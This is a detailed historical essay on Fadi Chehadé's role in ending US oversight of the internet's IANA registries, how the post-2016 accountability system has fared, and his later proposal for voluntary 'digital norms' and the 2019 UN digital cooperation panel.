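# Fadi Chehadé, the IANA stewardship transition and its use as a model for governing AI

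## The US role in the internet's registries and Chehadé's case against it, 2012 to early 2014

Fadi Chehadé is a Lebanese-born American technology executive who from 2012 to March 2016 ran ICANN, the California non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names. The plan to end the US government's oversight of the internet's central registries was developed during those years, and the oversight ended on 1 October 2016. Chehadé later proposed using the way ICANN and similar bodies work as a model for governing artificial intelligence. The strength of that proposal depends partly on what the US government had controlled and why he thought its role had to end.

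### The registries and the contract

Computers on the internet can find one another only because they all use the same lists of names and numbers. The work of keeping these lists is called the IANA functions, after the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority. The best-known function concerns the top level of the domain name system, the system that turns a name such as example.org into a machine's numerical address. The master file for that level, the root zone, lists every top-level domain, such as .com or .ru, and the servers that answer for it. IANA staff also allocate blocks of internet addresses to five regional registries, which pass them on to network operators, and record the codes that internet protocols use, such as port 21 for file transfer. Names and numbers must be unique because traffic goes astray if two networks claim the same address or one name has two different answers.

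Jon Postel did much of this for decades. In 1972, as a graduate student in Los Angeles, he proposed "a czar (me?)" to hand out the numbers, according to *Overview and History of the IANA Functions* (2014), a report by ICANN's Security and Stability Advisory Committee. He kept the lists as a sideline to research funded by the US Department of Defense. ICANN traces its founding to 1998, when the US government committed to handing the domain name system over to a new non-profit. But the government kept a role. NTIA, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, signed its first stand-alone contract with ICANN for the IANA functions in February 2000 and was still issuing new versions in July 2012.

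### One change to the root zone

Suppose a country's registry wants to retire one of its name servers, the machines that answer queries about the country's domain, and put another in its place. Before the transition the change went like this:

1. The registry logs in to ICANN's system, edits the entry and submits the request.
2. ICANN checks that the registry's administrative and technical contacts both agree, and that the new server meets the technical requirements. It sends the request to NTIA, with a copy to Verisign, the American company that maintains the root zone file and also runs .com.
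3. NTIA checks that ICANN followed its procedures, then authorises Verisign to proceed.
4. Verisign edits the file and signs it cryptographically. Twice a day it places the current version on its distribution servers, and the 13 root servers copy it from there.
5. Verisign reports back, ICANN confirms that the change is live, and the registry hears that the job is done.

Step 3, the American part, was limited. NTIA's slides on its own role (2014) list what its staff checked for: a secure transmission, the standard set of information, ICANN's certification that it had followed procedure, and a request for authorisation. NTIA therefore largely relied on ICANN's word. It received 47 root zone changes in November 2014, answered all requests within 24 hours, and described its involvement as "judgment free" about content. According to NTIA's *Q and A on IANA Stewardship Transition* (2016), it had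 no operational role in addresses or protocol codes. The root zone also covers only the top level, so an edit there could misdirect the whole of .ru, but it could not single out one website under it or let anyone read people's email.

Still, no change could enter the root without NTIA's approval. Karl Auerbach, a former ICANN director, argued in a comment under CircleID's *NTIA Reveals How It Manages the Root Zone* (2014) that NTIA could abandon its own steps whenever it liked. He wrote that it could ignore what ICANN sent or give Verisign its own instructions. On that reading, the US government could have ordered the deletion of a hostile country's domain. It is less clear whether the order would have taken effect, because the root server operators were not parties to the contract. Chehadé told the journalist Barton Gellman, in Worth's *A Conversation With Fadi Chehadé*, that when South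 Sudan became a country, even ICANN could not order the operators to add .ss. He said they always complied, but he had no legal authority over them.

The US government's more usable power came from the contract itself, which ICANN had to win again every few years. Steve DelBianco, the head of the trade association NetChoice and an officer of ICANN's Business Constituency, made this argument in CircleID's *‘Rethinking ICANN’ is Not a One-Man Job* (2013). In the Affirmation of Commitments, a pact with the US government, ICANN had promised periodic reviews of its conduct. DelBianco thought only the need to win the contract again kept ICANN from abandoning that promise. NTIA's day-to-day work could fairly be called clerical, but the contract gave it leverage over ICANN.

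### Why the American role became a liability

Many governments regard their country's domain as a national resource, and an official in Washington had to sign off on every change to it. The official never reviewed the substance of the changes, but that did little to ease the governments' objections. In *Finding a Formula for Brazil*, Milton Mueller and Ben Wagner, two scholars of internet governance, trace the dispute to the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN process that ran from 2003 to 2005. They write that nearly all the other governments there objected to America's sole oversight of ICANN. The US did not change its position. In a 2008 letter, quoted in CircleID's *US in Control of Internet Root Zone*, NTIA told ICANN that it had no plans even to discuss changing anyone's role in managing the root zone file.

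This reflected a larger disagreement about who should make rules for the internet. ICANN's defenders favour multistakeholder governance, in which companies, engineers, civil society and governments all take part and governments do not decide alone. It differs from ordinary public consultation in its claim that people outside government share in the decision itself. According to Mueller and Wagner, ICANN's founders spoke of "private sector-led" governance and deliberately kept governments out of decision-making seats, and "multistakeholder" became the justification only later, during the UN summit. China, Russia, Brazil, South Africa and many developing countries preferred to place such decisions with the UN or its telecoms agency, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), where only states vote. In 2012 these states voted for a revised ITU treaty, and the US, Japan and the European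 governments voted against it.

Chehadé had just arrived at ICANN. His most relevant earlier work was RosettaNet, a non-profit he founded in the late 1990s to write common standards for the data that businesses exchange. Microsoft, IBM, Hewlett-Packard, Nokia and others backed it, though no regulator required them to. ICANN would naturally appeal to someone with that history.

In the summer of 2013, Edward Snowden disclosed the scale of surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA). Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, whose own phone the agency had reportedly monitored, denounced the surveillance at the UN General Assembly on 24 September. Chehadé told Gellman that the leaks made heads of government curious about who ran the internet, and quoted the vice president of a large South American country as saying, "We like power. We're going to take care of that." Chehadé also had a personal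 grievance, because he felt that the surveillance betrayed the freedoms he had moved to the West to enjoy. He had grown up in Lebanon under Syrian influence, where informants got colleagues of his killed or tortured.

On 7 October 2013 the heads of ten organisations that run the internet's technical infrastructure met in Uruguay and issued the *Montevideo Statement on the Future of Internet Cooperation* (W3C, 2013). Chehadé signed for ICANN, alongside the leaders of the five regional address registries, the Internet Society and the main standards bodies. The signatories deplored the surveillance, warned against national fragmentation of the internet, and called for "accelerating the globalization of ICANN and IANA functions", so that all stakeholders, "including all governments", would take part "on an equal footing".

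People who disagreed with each other could all welcome that last phrase. It might mean that no government should outrank the others, which is a complaint about the US, or that governments should sit as equals beside companies and engineers, which would give them more than their advisory role at ICANN. The signatories also did not say what should replace NTIA. The Internet Governance Project's *The Core Internet Institutions Abandon the US Government* (2013) reports that Mueller, who wrote it, talked to some of the participants and found them thinking about new forms of multistakeholder oversight but without a detailed blueprint. He had wanted the US to give up its role for nearly ten years, but only if an international agreement defined what ICANN could and could not do.

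### Brasília, São Paulo and the question of a mandate

Chehadé went straight from Montevideo to Brasília on an unplanned visit. According to Mueller and Wagner, the communications minister, who favoured the ITU, at first kept him from seeing President Rousseff. When Chehadé did see her, he asked her "to elevate her leadership to a new level" in the search for a new model of governance. On 9 October she announced that Brazil would host a summit of governments, industry, civil society and academia the following April, as *Brazil to host Internet governance summit next year* (2013) reported that day.

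ICANN's alliance with Brazil was odd, since Brazil belonged to the camp that wanted states in charge. ICANN's leaders explained their reasoning two weeks later. The ITU had a major conference coming in 2014, and a review of the UN summit would follow. "Today we don't have an alternative to offer," said Chris Disspain, a member of ICANN's board, according to CircleID's *ICANN Explains Brazil Meeting Initiative* (2013). He feared that governments would take over by default, and the meeting in Brazil was supposed to supply the alternative.

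ICANN's business members objected at once. DelBianco thought Brazil and ICANN wanted incompatible things from "globalization", and he asked where Chehadé had got the authority to pursue it. He couldn't recall the community discussing the Montevideo text and could find no record of a board vote.

The board had in fact passed a resolution on "Internet Coordination" on 28 September, four days after Rousseff's speech, but it withheld the text until 17 November (ICANN, *Approved Board Resolutions*, 2013). Chehadé disclosed the resolution's existence to ICANN's council for generic domain names shortly before publication. Philip Corwin, who also belonged to the Business Constituency, reported in *ICANN Internet Governance Initiatives Sanctioned by Secret September Board Resolution* that Chehadé told the council's members, "I'm tired of being defensive." After publication, DelBianco (2013) accepted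 in *ICANN Board's secret September resolution on internet governance* that the resolution "gave Fadi a mandate" for both Montevideo and Brazil. ICANN classed the matter as administrative and therefore not needing public comment, in a passage that a critic quoted on the mailing list of 1net (2014), a discussion forum that ICANN had helped to set up.

Chehadé had his board's authority, so the charge that he acted alone is wrong. The complaint behind it is still valid, because he began a campaign for bottom-up governance in a very top-down way, without the agreement of the stakeholders in whose name he spoke. They could hardly have agreed or refused during the seven weeks that the resolution stayed secret.

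Some of those stakeholders still welcomed the result. ALAC (2013), the ICANN committee that represents individual internet users, congratulated Chehadé and said he was acting on proposals it had made in 2012. Mueller and Wagner found that civil society groups inside ICANN, normally among its critics, were warmer towards him than businesses were.

The meeting, NETmundial, took place in São Paulo on 23 and 24 April 2014. Participants agreed on a non-binding statement that favoured decisions by consensus among all stakeholders and anticipated international control of ICANN by September 2015. They treated mass surveillance gently and left out the words "net neutrality", which Brazil had at first supported. Russia, China, Iran and India were among the governments unhappy with the text, because they wanted states to manage the internet together. The project had begun in anger at the NSA, but American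 officials celebrated its result in the NTIA's post *A Major Win for the Open Internet* (2014). The project achieved the aim Disspain had described, at least for the moment, because there was now an alternative to point to.

### The argument from rival roots

One difficulty with Chehadé's case was that he also described the US role as small. In a January 2014 interview with the broadcaster C-SPAN, he called American oversight "a very minimal function" and denied that the US controlled the internet. That March, Corwin asked on CircleID why it mattered whether anyone trusted the US if it had no control to lose. He added that who held the IANA contract made no difference to the NSA's ability to spy.

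Corwin was right about the spying, but Chehadé's better answer was about how other countries might respond. He gave it most fully to Gellman, some time after NETmundial. He argued that the internet is one network partly because everyone consults the same root. If there were two roots, a user could type in a Russian address and "end up in some other place". Governments had told him that they had their own roots and would start using them unless ICANN's became transparent and free of any single government's influence. On this view, the size of the American role hardly matters, because even a formality can drive other countries away if they believe a rival holds it, and a split would harm everyone.

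The threat of a rival root was technically easy to carry out. The protocol sets no limit on the number of separate namespaces, as ICANN's SSAC notes, and the machines that look up names for users find the root through a short list of addresses, which their operators can change. A government with authority over its internet providers could redirect most of its country's lookups. A rival root that copied ICANN's exactly would be harmless, and even a sensible precaution against a deletion. But once the two differed, names would lead to different places inside and outside the country, and its own exporters and banks would be among the first to suffer.

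There is little evidence that any government meant to go that far. Chehadé named none, and his word is the only evidence of the threats. One of his own stories suggests otherwise. He said the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, proposed a German internet after learning that her phone had been tapped, saw within a day that it was not feasible, and took a European version to Paris, where the French declined. A reader who commented under Corwin's article did offer a precedent, without citing a source. The reader wrote that China had sold Chinese-script versions of .com and .net names outside ICANN's root, and that this had pushed ICANN into dealing with non-Latin domains. If that is accurate, it suggests that a large country would probably carry out such a threat by splitting off partially and using the split to bargain.

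The danger of a takeover by governments was much better documented. It had been the subject of a decade of diplomacy and a recent treaty vote, and it was the one ICANN's own leaders talked about in October 2013. It also carried more weight in Washington. NTIA announced in March 2014 that it intended to give up its role. When NTIA officials defended the decision two years later, they did not mention rival roots but warned that calls for a government-run system would "only grow louder" if the US stayed.

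## The handover and how it has held up, 2014 to 2026

On 14 March 2014 NTIA asked ICANN to bring together everyone with a stake in the registries and draw up a plan to replace the American role. The plan had to have broad support, strengthen multistakeholder governance, keep the domain name system secure and stable, satisfy the organisations that rely on the IANA functions, and keep the internet open. Almost any sensible plan could meet those conditions, but NTIA would also refuse any plan that handed its role to governments or an intergovernmental organisation, which ruled out the ITU. The existing contract ran until 30 September 2015, so the planners had about eighteen months.

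NTIA described the move as the last phase of a privatisation that the US had planned since 1997. Chehadé (2015), in *Testimony of Fadi Chehadé*, similarly told a Senate committee that it was the "logical extension" of long-standing American policy. But in 2008 NTIA had refused even to discuss changing anyone's role in the root zone. Mueller, whose history of the transition, *Declaring Independence in Cyberspace*, appeared in 2025, told Hendrix (2025), in *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us About the Future*, that the US held on for so long because few people trusted ICANN to run things alone. By his account, Washington changed its mind after the 2012 treaty conference, where other governments kept pointing out that one government oversaw a supposedly private body. Snowden's leaks then added to the pressure. Mueller's explanation fits the record better than the claim that the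 US was following a long-standing plan.

### Three plans and a missing question

The IANA functions serve three sets of customers, and each set wrote its own plan for the transition. The IANA Stewardship Transition Coordination Group, made up of 30 people from 13 communities, formed in July 2014 and asked for the plans that September. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open body that writes internet protocols, wrote the plan for protocol codes, and the five regional registries wrote the plan for addresses. Both plans arrived in January 2015 and called for few changes. The domain name community took until the summer because its working group had 152 participants, including registries, businesses, governments and civil society groups, and far more to argue about. The coordination group then combined the three plans, unedited, in its 199-page *Proposal to Transition the Stewardship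 of the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA)* (2015).

NTIA's request did not cover ICANN's accountability for policy decisions, such as which new domains to allow. *Legal Mechanisms for Governing the Transition of Key Domain Name Functions* (Shull, Twomey and Yoo, 2017) distinguishes this from performing the IANA functions, which customers agreed ICANN did well. The paper calls American oversight of policy "largely symbolic". In 2011, for example, the Obama administration disagreed with an ICANN decision on .xxx but declined to reverse it. Still, many people had counted on the US to step in if ICANN went badly wrong. On the day of the announcement, Mueller warned that ICANN, like any organisation, wanted autonomy and would need "countervailing forces" to keep it in check (CircleID, 2014).

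ICANN's stakeholders soon made the same demand. At ICANN's London meeting in June 2014, the groups concerned with generic domains such as .com issued their first joint statement, calling for a way to hold the board to account. In August, ICANN's staff published a process for this, built around two separate groups. Nearly every part of the community signed a letter questioning it, and Corwin, in *GNSO, ccNSO, GAC, ALAC and SSAC Issue Unprecedented Joint Letter*, was surprised that even the governments' committee had signed. According to ICANN, most commenters wanted a single group drawn from the whole community, and they got one. By February 2015 it had 25 members and more than 130 other participants. The group tested its ideas against 38 imagined crises, including one in which a government forces its internet providers to use a different root.

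The work took a great deal of time, much of it unpaid. Chehadé told the Senate that by February 2015 the planners had held 90 meetings and calls, totaling 190 hours, and exchanged over 9,700 emails. ICANN and others had also held more than 250 events in at least 63 countries to explain and discuss the transition. By June he put the total for meetings and calls at more than 400 hours.

### Chehadé, the board and the right to sue

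Chehadé assured the senators that he was "not imposing any deadline" and that he and the board were open to considering any recommendation, including a community role in removing directors. He kept the first promise, at least at first. In July 2015 he told Lever (*End of US oversight role 'strengthens' Internet*, 2015) that the transition would move to mid-2016 so that the community could finish its work and the US government and Congress could review it.

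The accountability group's lawyers advised that the community would need a legal right to sue ICANN if the board broke the bylaws. Under California law a non-profit's members have such a right, so the group proposed giving ICANN a "Sole Member", a legal entity run by the stakeholder groups. In a call on 2 September 2015, the directors said they fully supported the group's aims but wanted the Sole Member dropped. They preferred binding arbitration, whose results a court could enforce. According to *Anger as ICANN’s member flops before board* (Murphy, 2015), the board had no answer when members of the group asked who would bring a case if there were no legal entity to do so.

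"There is absolutely no new proposal," Chehadé told them. In the same call he said that the board wanted a different mechanism only for "enforceability". Enforceability was the point in dispute, because without it the community could only ask the board to respect its powers.

The board had serious reasons. Keith Drazek, who worked for Verisign and took part in the accountability group, summarised them in a list that Domain Mondo (2015) published. The member would be new and untested, and nobody could show in time for a September 2016 handover that it would resist capture. The stakeholder groups that would run it were not very accountable themselves. Two technical committees wanted to stay advisory, which would leave the member unrepresentative. One participant from the non-commercial users' group agreed with the whole list, so the board was not alone in its concerns. Ira Magaziner, who had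 worked on ICANN's creation in the Clinton administration, also thought the group had gone too far. He said its job was to replace the American backstop, not to redesign ICANN.

A critic in CircleID (2015) complained that the board must have been close to its view by July but told the group only at a meeting in Los Angeles in late September. He had the date slightly wrong, as the call three weeks earlier shows. His complaint about July is still reasonable, because board members attended the group's meetings that month and the group published its draft soon afterwards.

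The Los Angeles meeting ended without agreement. On 5 October the board also objected to the fallback, according to Domaining Africa's *IANA Transition Standoff*. The fallback was the "designator" model, in which a community body has the legal right to appoint and remove directors but lacks a member's wider powers. The final plan was close to that model. It has no member, but a community body can remove directors and enforce its powers under California law.

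Chehadé announced in May 2015 that he would leave, and he left in March 2016, as the plan went to NTIA. He deserves much of the credit for the political opening and for defending the project in Washington. Other people developed most of the plan, and on accountability the community had to overcome his staff's process and then his board's objections.

### What replaced the contract

The staff who keep the registries now work for Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), a subsidiary that ICANN set up to do this work. ICANN has a contract with PTI for domain names. The regional registries have their own contract with ICANN for addresses, which sets service levels, and the IETF kept its existing agreements.

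A country's registry that wants to replace one of its name servers now submits the request to PTI. PTI makes the same checks ICANN used to make and sends the request to Verisign, which publishes the change without waiting for NTIA's approval.

Before the switch, ICANN and Verisign ran the old and new systems side by side for 90 days to make sure both produced identical files. According to a 2022 retrospective by seven participants in the transition, including Drazek and Carter, the agreement that now binds Verisign to ICANN has an eight-year term and sets time limits for publishing normal and emergency changes. After three years, the community could also require ICANN to give Verisign's job to someone else.

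Nobody outside the two companies approves each change any more. A committee of customers monitors PTI's performance, and periodic reviews can recommend ending its contract. The planners relied mainly on this ability to change operators, which the address and protocol communities also have. It replaces the leverage NTIA had whenever the IANA contract came up for renewal. But an operator that lost the work could cause problems for its successor if it still owned the name "IANA" and the iana.org address. The address community therefore insisted that someone else own the name and address, and both were transferred to the IETF Trust, which holds the IETF's intellectual property.

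Changing the registry operator would do nothing about a bad policy decision by ICANN's board. For that the planners created the Empowered Community, a legal association of five groups. They represent the regional address registries, the country-code domains, the generic domains, individual users and governments. The Empowered Community can:

- reject ICANN's budgets, its strategic plans and ordinary changes to its bylaws
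- approve or block changes to the fundamental bylaws and sales of major assets
- appoint directors, and remove one of them or the whole board
- inspect ICANN's records and take disputes to independent review.

According to ICANN's guide for the groups, an ordinary bylaw change takes effect unless someone petitions against it within 21 days and at least three of the five groups then reject it. A change to the fundamental bylaws needs approval from at least three groups. Chehadé had described this part well, comparing it to amending the US Constitution and saying that changing the "sacred" bylaws should take more than the agreement of 16 directors. He was less accurate when he said that no new entity would supervise ICANN, because the Empowered Community can dismiss ICANN's directors, although it has no staff to monitor ICANN from day to day.

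### The opposition in Washington

Congress mainly feared that hostile governments would take over the role the US gave up. The Benton Institute's *Preserving the Multistakeholder Model of Internet Governance* (2015) reports that the Senate committee that heard Chehadé worried that foreign powers might act through intergovernmental institutions "or other surrogates". In July 2014, Senators John Thune and Marco Rubio had demanded that ICANN keep governments off its board, limit them to giving advice, and write the reviews from the Affirmation of Commitments into its bylaws. Chehadé replied that the bylaws already barred government representatives from voting seats on the board, and that the accountability group was working on the reviews, which later went into the bylaws.

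At a House hearing in July 2015, members also asked whether ICANN would stay in the US and whether it enforced its own contracts. The Register's *ICANN running the global internet?* (2015) found Chehadé convincing on the first question and weak on the second. He pointed out that ICANN's compliance staff had grown from six to more than 30, but even Lawrence Strickling, the head of NTIA, wouldn't defend ICANN's enforcement record. Chehadé had said that a move from California would require two-thirds of the board, but the final rules require three-quarters, plus the Empowered Community's written approval.

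Chehadé and Strickling also told the House that the governments' committee would remain purely advisory. That turned out to be only partly true. The committee still advises the board, but it also has one of the five places in the Empowered Community, which gives it a say in whether directors keep their jobs. It needs the support of other groups to do much with that place.

Senator Ted Cruz, who was running for president, led the later opposition. According to Mueller, Cruz and his allies said that President Obama was giving the internet to Russia and China, and that censorship would follow. However, control of the root zone does not give anyone the power to remove a particular website or article. Chehadé replied that America's special role gave other governments their best argument for demanding one too. He wrote in June 2015 that without a transition, they might try to capture the system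 or break away from it.

The domain investor Michael Berkens objected in *ICANN CEO Fadi Writes On Huffington Post* (2015) that Russia or China could still break away later if they disliked what an unsupervised ICANN did. Chehadé had asked about the status quo, "Why take that chance?", and Berkens asked the same about the transition. His objection was fair, because the transition removed one grievance but could not guarantee that governments would stay.

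Murphy (2015), in *ICANN on “knife edge” after accountability impasse*, reported that Cruz had also asked the Government Accountability Office in September 2015 whether the root zone file was government property. If it was, NTIA might need Congress's permission to give it away. The office answered a year later that it probably was not. In the last days of September 2016, Arizona, Nevada, Oklahoma and Texas sued, arguing that the file was government property and that ICANN might restrict speech once nobody supervised it. On the afternoon of 30 September, a federal judge in Texas refused to stop the handover. The contract expired at midnight, according to Managing IP's *Domain name system transitions to private sector*.

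### The record since 2016

The registries have kept working. IANA (2026) reported a sixteenth consecutive exception-free audit of the key that secures the root zone. ICANN planned to replace that key for the first time in October 2017, but network data raised doubts about whether everyone was ready. It waited exactly a year, then replaced the key successfully.

A harder test came in 2022, when Ukraine's government asked ICANN to revoke Russia's country domains after the Russian invasion. ICANN refused, saying it had "no sanction-levying authority" and had to stay neutral. This is the best evidence for Chehadé's case, because an American company kept a US adversary's domains in the root during a war. It doesn't prove that the transition made the difference, since NTIA had never been known to delete a country's domain either. ICANN is still subject to American law, including sanctions, and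 Drazek and colleagues list its jurisdiction among the problems that need more work.

Their overall verdict in 2022 was favourable. By then nobody had used any of the Empowered Community's powers, which they took as a sign of success. They thought the board knew what the community could do and avoided provoking it, for instance by blocking the sale of the company that runs .org. But they had helped to design the system, and the powers may also have gone unused because five very different groups rarely agree to use them.

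Events since then lend some support to the second reading. ICANN's bylaws require a community-led review of its accountability every five years, and the last one finished in 2020. In May 2025 the board postponed the next one indefinitely so that ICANN could instead discuss how it should conduct reviews at all. Murphy (2025), in *ICANN’s mighty overlord flexes on transparency*, gives the case for a pause, which is that volunteers were overloaded and ICANN had not yet carried out all the recommendations of the last review. ALAC, the committee for individual users, became the first group to try to start a formal challenge through the Empowered Community. The attempt needed support from two other groups and no more than one objection, and it failed.

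The board then approved a bylaw amendment in May 2026 that temporarily suspended several required reviews. ALAC petitioned to reject it, arguing in its *Rejection Action Petition Notice* (2026) that ICANN had missed its own deadlines and was now changing the rules to excuse the delay. ALAC calculated that the next accountability review might not report until September 2029, nine years after the last. No other group supported the petition, and it lapsed on 9 June, according to the Empowered Community Administration's *Rejection Process Termination Notice* (2026).

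DelBianco worried in 2013 that ICANN would abandon these reviews once it no longer had to compete for the IANA contract. His worry now looks well founded, even though the reviews were moved into the bylaws to prevent this. The other four groups may have agreed that a pause was sensible, in which case the system worked as its designers intended. But the check on the board is weak if the groups that must use it are too tired of reviews to insist on them. The narrower review of PTI's work has fared better. Its second round produced four recommendations, which the board approved in September 2025, according to ICANN's *Second IANA Naming Function Review (IFR2)*.

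Mueller still regards the transition as a major achievement. He told Hendrix that it brought "a complete overhaul" of ICANN's bylaws and accountability, and that people underrate how unusual it was to create a global institution independent of states. He also thinks supporters of multistakeholder governance were naive about participation. Taking part requires time and money, so specialists and companies with a commercial interest end up doing most of the work.

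The most recent dispute concerns the IANA name and trademarks. The 2016 agreements set up a community group to oversee how the IETF Trust looked after them. Crépin-Leblond (2026), in *IANA Intellectual Property*, alleges that this group never met, and that the trust appears to have transferred the trademarks to a new corporation without the group's permission. He adds that one person then seems to have signed a licence between the two organisations on behalf of both. He says the new agreements that the parties circulated in February 2026 would leave out the oversight group. He wrote in a personal capacity and asked for an independent investigation, but did not claim to have established that anyone broke the law. The dispute does not affect how the registries run today, but it would matter if a community tried to replace the operator, because the community would need clear rights to the IANA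 name.

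## From internet registries to rules for all digital technology, 2016 to 2020

After leaving ICANN in March 2016, Chehadé joined the private equity firm Abry Partners and advised the head of the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual meeting of business and political leaders at Davos. In 2017 he was also a fellow at Oxford, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Digital norms*. *Digital norms* introduces his plan for applying ICANN's way of working well beyond domain names. He wrote the plan with Nora Abusitta, who had been a senior vice president under him at ICANN.

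### Three layers and six principles

In *Digital Norms*, Chehadé and Abusitta (2019) divide the digital world into three layers. The infrastructure layer consists of more than 70,000 networks that connect some 25 billion devices. The logical layer, where ICANN works, supplies the names and addresses that let those devices find each other. The economic and societal layer is everything that people and machines do using the other two. They argue that companies, governments and civil society have built orderly institutions for the infrastructure and logical layers, but nothing comparable for the economic and societal layer.

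Chehadé and Abusitta blame a lack of understanding on all sides. Governments make rules within borders that digital companies cross freely, and often think in terms of old telecoms policy. Companies can no longer credibly deny responsibility for what their products do to society. Users want more protection but don't know how to make themselves heard. Chehadé and Abusitta also describe as "quaint" the belief, common among internet pioneers, that everything online should stay open and need nobody's permission.

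The top layer had more rules than this suggests. The EU's data protection law had applied since 2018, and Chehadé noted elsewhere that Apple's chief executive wanted an American version of it. But the layer lacked rules that applied across borders.

Chehadé and Abusitta want any new system to follow six principles, which they credit with decades of success in the lower layers:

- polycentricity: many specialised centres, loosely coordinated
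- subsidiarity: dealing with each issue at the most local level possible
- resiliency: a balance of power between sectors, with no control from the top
- openness: transparent processes that are easy to join
- inclusivity: accountability to all stakeholders and representation for them
- innovation: quick responses to technical change.

### How a norm would come about

The system produces digital norms, which are voluntary rules that anyone may adopt free of charge. Each norm comes with detailed specifications, operating procedures, guidance and incentives for adopters, a way to verify compliance, a maintenance plan and a process for settling disputes.

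A temporary "norm design network" writes it, typically in less than 12 months. At the core are about a dozen experts at most, who volunteer their time and elect their own chair. A wider circle of participants can see all of the core group's work and comment on it at set times. Any stakeholders can start a network. If they were worried about hidden advertising aimed at children, for example, they would:

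1. Define the issue and place it in one of four categories.
2. Choose the most local level at which a norm is needed, whether national, regional or transnational.
3. Decide what type of network the job requires.
4. Agree on what the network will produce.
5. Recruit the experts, who in this case might include advertisers, child psychologists and consumer regulators.

Because the networks dissolve, longer-lived institutions such as foundations, think tanks and universities would act as "platforms" for them. A platform helps find issues and recruit experts, provides money and tools, and publicises the finished norm, but must not interfere with a network's membership or conclusions.

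A single "network of networks" would coordinate everything. It would keep a public map of issues and norms, raise money from independent funders and promote common values. The authors suggest using the 2014 NETmundial principles as those values. They worry that, as the only such body, it could become a central authority. To prevent that, they propose rotating its duties among the platforms each year, dividing the duties, or having the platforms and networks oversee it.

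In an article from the same year, Chehadé and Anne-Marie Slaughter, a former director of policy planning at the US State Department, called for a slightly stronger centre. Their hub would "activate" the networks and make sure that they included the relevant experts. This role would make the hub powerful, because a dozen people cannot represent everyone affected by a rule on facial recognition or health records.

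Chehadé and Abusitta separate writing norms from enforcing them mainly for speed, since a group that only publishes advice doesn't have to wait for governments to agree on a treaty. Their system would have no coercive powers and would rely on influence, moral pressure and economic incentives, "which may prove sufficient". If those fail, a government can turn a norm into law and enforce it through its own courts and agencies, which Slaughter and Chehadé call a last resort. States also have less reason to fight over a body that cannot give orders than they had to fight over the root zone. The drawback is that companies can ignore the norms, even ones they agree with.

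### The pilot norm

The World Economic Forum became the first platform in late 2017. Its network took on the security of internet-connected industrial devices, such as the sensors and controllers in power grids and airports. The Forum's *Insecure and open to attack* (2017) compares the plan for corporate compliance to the early days of electricity, when deaths from shocks were costing life insurers money. Underwriters Laboratories, founded in 1894, wrote safety standards for electrical machines. Insurers charged less to those who met the standards and more to those who didn't, and many towns put the standards in their building codes.

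More than 24 companies, governments, universities and other organisations helped to write the new norm, the *Industrial Internet of Things Safety and Security Protocol*, which the Forum published in April 2018. According to the summary *Industrial Internet of Things*, it sets several requirements, including up-to-date encryption, prompt software patches, barriers between the parts of a system and a procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. The network therefore produced a detailed norm within the one-year limit in Chehadé's design.

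Adoption was much slower. A year later, the World Economic Forum's *Global Action Needed to Curb New Risks From Smart Tech Spending Boom* (2019) said that the protocol was "being implemented and tested", starting with aviation and electricity, and that the Forum was recruiting organisations for pilots. By the end of 2019, the Forum's *Technology Governance* mentioned only the aviation pilot, in which more than 25 participants were working on a way to measure risk against a common standard. In January 2020, the Forum's aviation group, which included regulators and the airlines' trade association, aimed to "identify challenges and initiatives", according to WTW's *Multi stakeholder mobilization to reinforce cyber resilience in global aviation* (2020).

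The Forum's updates don't mention any company that had adopted the protocol or any insurer that had changed its prices because of it. Some companies may have used it without announcing it, and two years is a short time for an industry as cautious as aviation. But Chehadé and Abusitta presented the pilot as a success, although it had shown only that experts could write a norm.

### What ICANN has that the design lacks

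By contrast, a company that wants to run a generic domain such as .org must sign a contract with ICANN that binds it to ICANN's policies. The company can't easily go elsewhere, because most internet users can't reach a domain outside the shared root zone. ICANN's stakeholders may write policy by consensus, but registries follow it because they need a place in the root zone.

The IETF has no such contracts and is closer to what Chehadé proposed. Its standards are voluntary, and companies adopt them because a device that doesn't follow them can't communicate with other devices. Chehadé's RosettaNet relied on the same incentive, since two businesses that want to exchange orders electronically both gain from using one format.

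A safety norm usually lacks that incentive. An insecure sensor connects to the network just as well as a secure one and costs less to make. A website that shows children hidden advertising still works, and may earn more. Chehadé kept the open groups of experts, the consensus and the published specifications, but left out the contracts and the unique root. For most of the issues he had in mind, nothing replaced the technical need to cooperate. His mention of economic incentives shows that he saw the problem, but the insurance scheme was his only worked example.

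Chehadé also drew on the internet bodies' methods, not on the transition. He and Abusitta name ICANN, the IETF, the regional address registries and others as hosts of expert networks, and call this a "proven network approach". Neither their paper nor Chehadé's article with Slaughter mentions the end of American oversight in 2016. That omission makes the history look simpler than it was. For most of the decades of success that Chehadé and Abusitta describe, NTIA had to approve every change to the root zone, which is hard to reconcile with their phrase "without centralized top-down control". Slaughter and Chehadé also list ICANN among "networks of national regulators", beside the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which is an odd grouping because governments don't run ICANN.

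### Three models at the United Nations

Chehadé got an unusually good chance to promote the idea in July 2018, when the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, appointed him to a 20-member High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation. The philanthropist Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, co-founder of the Chinese company Alibaba, led the panel. Its June 2019 report offered three possible designs, including COGOV, the "distributed co-governance architecture".

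Judging by the panel's text in EuroDIG's *Three possible architectures for global digital cooperation*, COGOV almost certainly came from Chehadé and Abusitta's proposal. Both have temporary networks, supporting platforms and a network of networks, both separate writing rules from enforcing them, and both use nearly the same list of internet bodies as models. The panel dropped the core of a dozen experts, added an annual forum, and called for special efforts to include developing countries and marginalised groups. It also warned that the experts who settle technical issues are "relatively homogenous", a weakness that Chehadé and Abusitta had not discussed.

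COGOV competed with two other proposals. The "IGF Plus" would enlarge the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual UN meeting that grew out of the 2005 summit and is open to everyone but makes no decisions. It would add a "policy incubator" to draft proposals for governments and other bodies, a help desk for countries that need advice, and a group to connect scattered negotiations. The "Digital Commons Architecture" drew on how states manage shared domains such as the sea and outer space. UN agencies, industry groups or others would each lead work on a topic and report to a yearly meeting, supported by a small UN secretariat. None of the three could issue binding rules.

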